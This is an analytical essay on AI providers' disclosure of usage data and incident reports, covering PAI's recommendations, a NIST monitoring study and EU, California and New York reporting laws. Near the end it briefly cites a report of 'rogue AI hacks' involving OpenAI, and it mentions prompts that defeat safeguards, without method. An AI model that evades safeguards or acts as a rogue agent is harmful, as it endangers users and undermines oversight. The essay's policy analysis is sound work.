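Modest samples are poor at detecting rare harm. At the same assumed rate, one million conversations would contain about ten harmful exchanges, fewer than the 15 that the first Economic Index required before it counted a task. The AI Observatory's 24,521 conversations would probably contain none. To measure such a harm, a provider would need to search far more of its logs with a test designed to detect it, then publish the number of cases found and the number of conversations searched. The usage data and incident reports that Pratt and Tanjaya request are therefore more useful together. Without both, the prevalence of most harms remains unknown, as PAI found again in 2026.

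### Who should hold the data

Companies have a reasonable case for publishing aggregate figures and keeping the conversations private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' plans, and every additional copy of the logs increases the risk of a leak. Detailed figures can also reveal commercial information. Internal analysis is also faster, because a team can revise its question many times without the privacy review needed before results leave the company.

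But this arrangement lets a company choose the questions, the categories and the results it releases. Gabriel Nicholas argued for wider access in a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American advocacy group. He describes a "use case information gap": companies let researchers test products for harmful uses but do not tell them how people use those products. Policymakers then cannot tell which harms are common enough to deserve their limited resources. Company reports have narrowed that gap since 2024, but outsiders still cannot check them. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

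Anthropic (2026) tested a compromise in a pilot that spring. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, wrote their own questions, which Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, applied to about 250,000 conversations per team. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that could help people break its rules, but it could not block inconvenient findings. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

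The researchers had more freedom than readers of a company report, but they still depended on Anthropic. Anthropic chose the three teams, paid for the runs and, according to its appendix, reviewed every cluster before sharing it. It altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards, affecting less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. The researchers never saw the underlying conversations, so they could not easily tell when a badly worded question had sorted people into the wrong groups. They practised on WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic found the process slow and resource-intensive, which may limit how many teams it can admit.

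In *Safe beyond sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that regulators should require companies to give outside assessors and vetted researchers access. As a precedent, they cite card companies, which continuously send anonymised payment data to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which publishes it for economic research. But they warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, so a public body should probably receive statistics rather than conversations.

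In Recommendation 2, Pratt and Tanjaya want providers and app developers to explore privacy-preserving techniques and agree contracts for sharing data. They also suggest legal safe harbours, which protect good-faith researchers from being sued or losing their accounts, and tools that let users consent to having their conversations included in research datasets. They call for specific access procedures for academics and civil society. The EU's Digital Services Act provides a model, under which regulators vet researchers and can require very large online platforms to give those researchers data for studying systemic risks.

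These routes suit different questions. Consent tools let researchers read whole conversations and follow up with participants, but volunteers will remain unrepresentative. Safe harbours make it easier to test a model but do not supply usage logs. Only access to a provider's own records, or a trustworthy count drawn from them, could establish how often a rare harm occurs. Recommendation 2 is weakest on this point because its key actions ask companies only to "explore" techniques and access procedures and to "foster" environments for sharing, which a company could do without giving any researcher access.

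## Why information stays private, and what governments were asked to do

Pratt and Tanjaya asked people who build, deploy and study foundation models why providers disclose so little. PAI formed a working group from 18 organisations and received 13 responses to a questionnaire on the benefits and difficulties of disclosure. The group met four times, and PAI then held a workshop for industry, civil society and academia. Contributors discussed the draft report in two more sessions and sent over 100 comments.

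A consultation like this is a good way to find obstacles that public documents would not reveal, such as a contract with no clause for passing on complaints, but a poor way to compare their importance. PAI chose the participants, there were only 13 answers, and Pratt and Tanjaya record which obstacles matter for each process but not how much. The participants included a member of the African Content Moderators Union and a British government official, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is on the list of contributors. Company staff may also find it easier to talk about privacy law than about their employer's fear of bad publicity.

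### Where an incident report gets stuck

Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient to take double the safe dose of her tablets, and she ends up in hospital. Before the company that built the underlying model can act, three things have to happen:

1. The patient connects her illness with the advice, saves the conversation and complains to the developer of the app.
2. The app developer checks the complaint and passes it to the model's provider.
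3. The provider works out whether its model or the app developer's changes caused the error, and alerts the staff who can fix it.

Nobody has settled who is responsible for each step. Participants in the consultation complained of "finger-pointing", where the app developer can blame the model and the provider can reply that the app developer should have tested it. The two companies may also disagree about whether this was a "serious incident", because the industry has no common definition. Companies that operate in several countries also face different rules in each.

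The evidence is also split between the app developer and the model provider. The developer has the conversation, but it contains health information that the developer may not be allowed to share without the patient's consent. If a hospital bought the app, the developer may also have promised to keep the hospital's use confidential. The provider knows the model but may never see the conversation. Even within one company, privacy and antitrust concerns can stop one team from sharing data with another.

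A provider with the full record still has reasons not to publish it. Publishing the case could invite a lawsuit, and competitors could use detailed usage figures to decide which customers to pursue. Providers also gain a greater competitive advantage from releasing quickly than from documenting carefully. Governments do not always press for more documentation, since some see lighter paperwork as a way to encourage innovation. Pratt and Tanjaya respond that openness can help innovation by building trust.

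If the provider decided to report the case anyway, it would have no agreed place to send the report. Existing incident databases lack the joint backing from industry and governments that would make reporting routine.

Open models make all of this harder, since their providers can neither log the conversation nor recall the model.

These five obstacles do not affect all providers equally. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own chatbots, so they often hold the conversations and receive complaints directly. They can publish counts in their own format without a shared standard, as Anthropic has done with usage. For them, commercial and legal caution is probably the main obstacle. For Meta, whose models often run on other companies' computers, the split of data between companies matters more. The consultation did not test these differences, but they fit PAI's finding that practices advanced significantly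 only where companies had a business reason to adopt them.

### A similar study by the US government

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a larger study of the same kind, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026). It drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the results match all five of the obstacles PAI identified.

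| Obstacle in the PAI report | Matching finding in the NIST study |
|---|---|
| No agreed norms | Practitioners lack trusted guidelines on what to monitor and how; incident databases each use their own criteria |
| Data split between parties | Developers often do not know how people use a model unless the company deploying it tells them |
| Competitive and legal caution | Companies have little incentive to report incidents and worry about lawsuits and trade secrets |
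| No shared database | No central body receives reports or organises a response |
| Open models | Outsiders find them harder to monitor, and developers cannot retract them |

One workshop participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" and added that the answer was still unclear.

Rao and colleagues also describe difficulties that PAI does not treat as separate obstacles: thorough monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to hire, and suppliers release new features faster than their customers can check them. These difficulties need different remedies, because a legal duty can overcome a company's reluctance to publish but will not give a small app developer the staff to investigate complaints.

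The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The NIST team started its literature search from five papers, including the PAI report, which it quotes on privacy contracts, competitive pressure and open models. Pratt reviewed a draft. Kevin Klyman, one of the NIST authors, had contributed to PAI's consultation and also worked on the 2025 transparency index. The workshop comments add the most because they come from a much larger group of practitioners, but they do not show how much each obstacle matters either.

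The NIST study is also narrower. It deals with monitoring an AI system and the components it interacts with directly, and leaves out adoption, economic trends and broad social indicators. It therefore supports PAI's case on incidents and feedback better than PAI's case for publishing usage by country or effects on jobs. Much of the study concerns whether organisations can find out what their systems are doing, which a company could do fully without publishing anything.

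### What PAI recommended

Pratt and Tanjaya begin with a general recommendation that does not depend on removing the obstacles first. Providers and app developers should publish, in aggregate, the information they already have on usage, incidents, violations, feedback and environmental impact. Organisations and governments should also fund research into effects on society, including independent research. Apart from Recommendation 2, on data sharing, the numbered recommendations each address one of the remaining obstacles:

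- **Recommendation 1, on norms.** Companies, researchers and civil society should agree how to document impacts, and standards bodies such as ISO and NIST could formalise the results. Pratt and Tanjaya think work on usage statistics and incident reports can start from existing research, while watermarks and indicators of synthetic content may need more study first.
- **Recommendation 3, on incentives.** Policymakers should identify where a lack of disclosure conflicts with their goals, consider guidance or binding rules there, and explore how to align them with the EU's code of practice.
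- **Recommendation 4, on infrastructure.** Governments should plan national systems for monitoring models after release.
- **Recommendation 5, on open models.** Providers should work with researchers, app developers and hosting services to find realistic ways of monitoring use. Options include digital "fingerprints" that help trace a model and safeguards that break the model if someone tries to remove them.

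Recommendation 3 is the most likely to change a reluctant company's behaviour, but its requests to policymakers are mostly to "review" and "explore". Recommendation 5 also has a technical problem, because a determined user can often remove identifying marks from AI-generated text, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite.

Recommendation 4 is easier to check because it has deadlines. Policymakers were to commit to investing in the necessary staff and structures by September 2025, and to draw up blueprints for incident monitoring by March 2026. By March 2027 they were to extend those structures to monitor the use of models above an agreed level of risk or capability.

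One of the two American databases that Pratt and Tanjaya offer as models is the Crash Report Sampling System, run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It collects a sample of police-reported crashes, which analysts use to weigh the costs and benefits of road safety measures. Unlike a collection of news stories, a properly drawn sample can support estimates for a whole country. But the system depends on police officers, who write reports regardless of who made the car. No one in a similar position writes a report when a chatbot gives bad advice in private, so an AI version would need another source of cases, such as hospital records or a random sample of conversations.

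The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, so that researchers, suppliers and customers know they are discussing the same one. Such identifiers would suit AI failures that other people can reproduce, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard. They would work less well for occasional errors, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. A catalogue of flaws also does not count the people each flaw has harmed. An AI monitoring system would probably need something from both approaches.

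### What governments had done by December 2026

The European Union and two American states have gone furthest on incident reporting. The table compares their rules for developers of the most capable models, using the version of California's law enacted in 2025.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting duty starts** | August 2025 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
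| **What developers report** | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Critical safety incidents, defined in similar terms |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Who receives reports** | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
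| **Public access** | No general duty to publish reports | Exempt from public records law; annual anonymised summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law |
| **Aggregate usage data** | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The EU published its final code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to report incidents involving models that pose "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the same reporting timetable as the code. After the initial report, a company sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A separate article of the Act covers high-risk AI systems and requires the company that provides the system to report incidents, even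 though it may not have built the underlying model.

New York opened the registration portal for its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a comparable Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

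These duties cover far less than PAI's definition of an incident. New York's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Other reportable events include the theft of a model's weights, but only if someone is hurt as a result. The New York and California rules would not cover the case of the patient who took a double dose. Her case might count as a serious incident in the EU if the model was covered and its provider learned what had happened.

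California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, Pho reported in September in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

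The EU and California have partly met PAI's deadlines. The EU had an office to receive incident reports before September 2025, and Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September. By March 2026 both governments had gone beyond a blueprint, because developers already had to report incidents. PAI can claim little credit, since work on both laws began before its report came out. Neither government has built the broad monitoring system that Pratt and Tanjaya had in mind, since the governments' channels collect only severe cases from the largest developers.

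International work has focused on making reports comparable. In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident. If governments adopted them, analysts could combine reports from different countries. But the framework is voluntary and does not require anyone to report incidents.

The US federal government has done less. NIST's study came out the same month as PAI's second deadline, but it lists problems and does not design a reporting system. In *New Report*, NIST invites comments on how it could help. According to a Taiwanese news article, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026.

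A federal law could even remove some existing duties. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would also override state laws. Either draft could leave the country with less incident reporting than it has now, unless Congress included a reporting duty.

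The March 2027 deadline for monitoring usage looks likely to be missed. None of the three sets of rules in the table requires developers to report how many people use a model, where they live or what they use it for. Signatories to the EU code must monitor their models after release to assess risk, but they don't have to produce usage statistics. Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's Model Documentation Form as an easy way for providers to record what the Act requires. The form covers a model's intended uses but not how people actually use it.

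Lawmakers could require more disclosure. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that the EU already makes online platforms and search engines publish usage figures by country. A similar rule for chatbots would raise harder privacy questions if it covered the subjects of conversations, but a count of users by country would reveal little about any individual user.

### Confidential reports and public ones

Governments have good reasons to keep individual incident reports confidential. Details of an unrepaired flaw could help someone exploit it, and an account of an overdose could identify the patient. A company may also be more candid with a regulator if its report will not appear in the news or in a lawsuit. The regulator can then demand technical details no company would publish, and warn other developers about a shared weakness.

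Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports securely between states. This would help states without their own reporting laws, but the public still wouldn't see the reports.

Under a purely private reporting system, outsiders cannot judge the regulator any better than they can judge the company. If New York received ten reports and acted on none, its residents might never know. A hospital choosing between two models could not compare their incident records, and researchers could not check whether incidents were becoming more common. These limits support Partnership on AI's 2026 warning that private disclosure cannot replace public transparency, although PAI does not object to confidential reports as such.

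Voluntary disclosure is still incomplete. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that Anthropic regularly published reports on the misuse of Claude and had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections, but it found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents. The promise to notify the government depends on a model's capabilities, so harm to a user would not trigger it.

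Regulators could keep each report confidential and publish only the totals. California's annual summary will be an early test of this approach, but because the law is limited to extreme events, there may be so few cases that the summary is uninformative or makes the companies easy to identify. A lower threshold would make the totals more useful but create more work for companies and regulators. Calculating rates from those totals would still take usage figures, which none of these rules requires.
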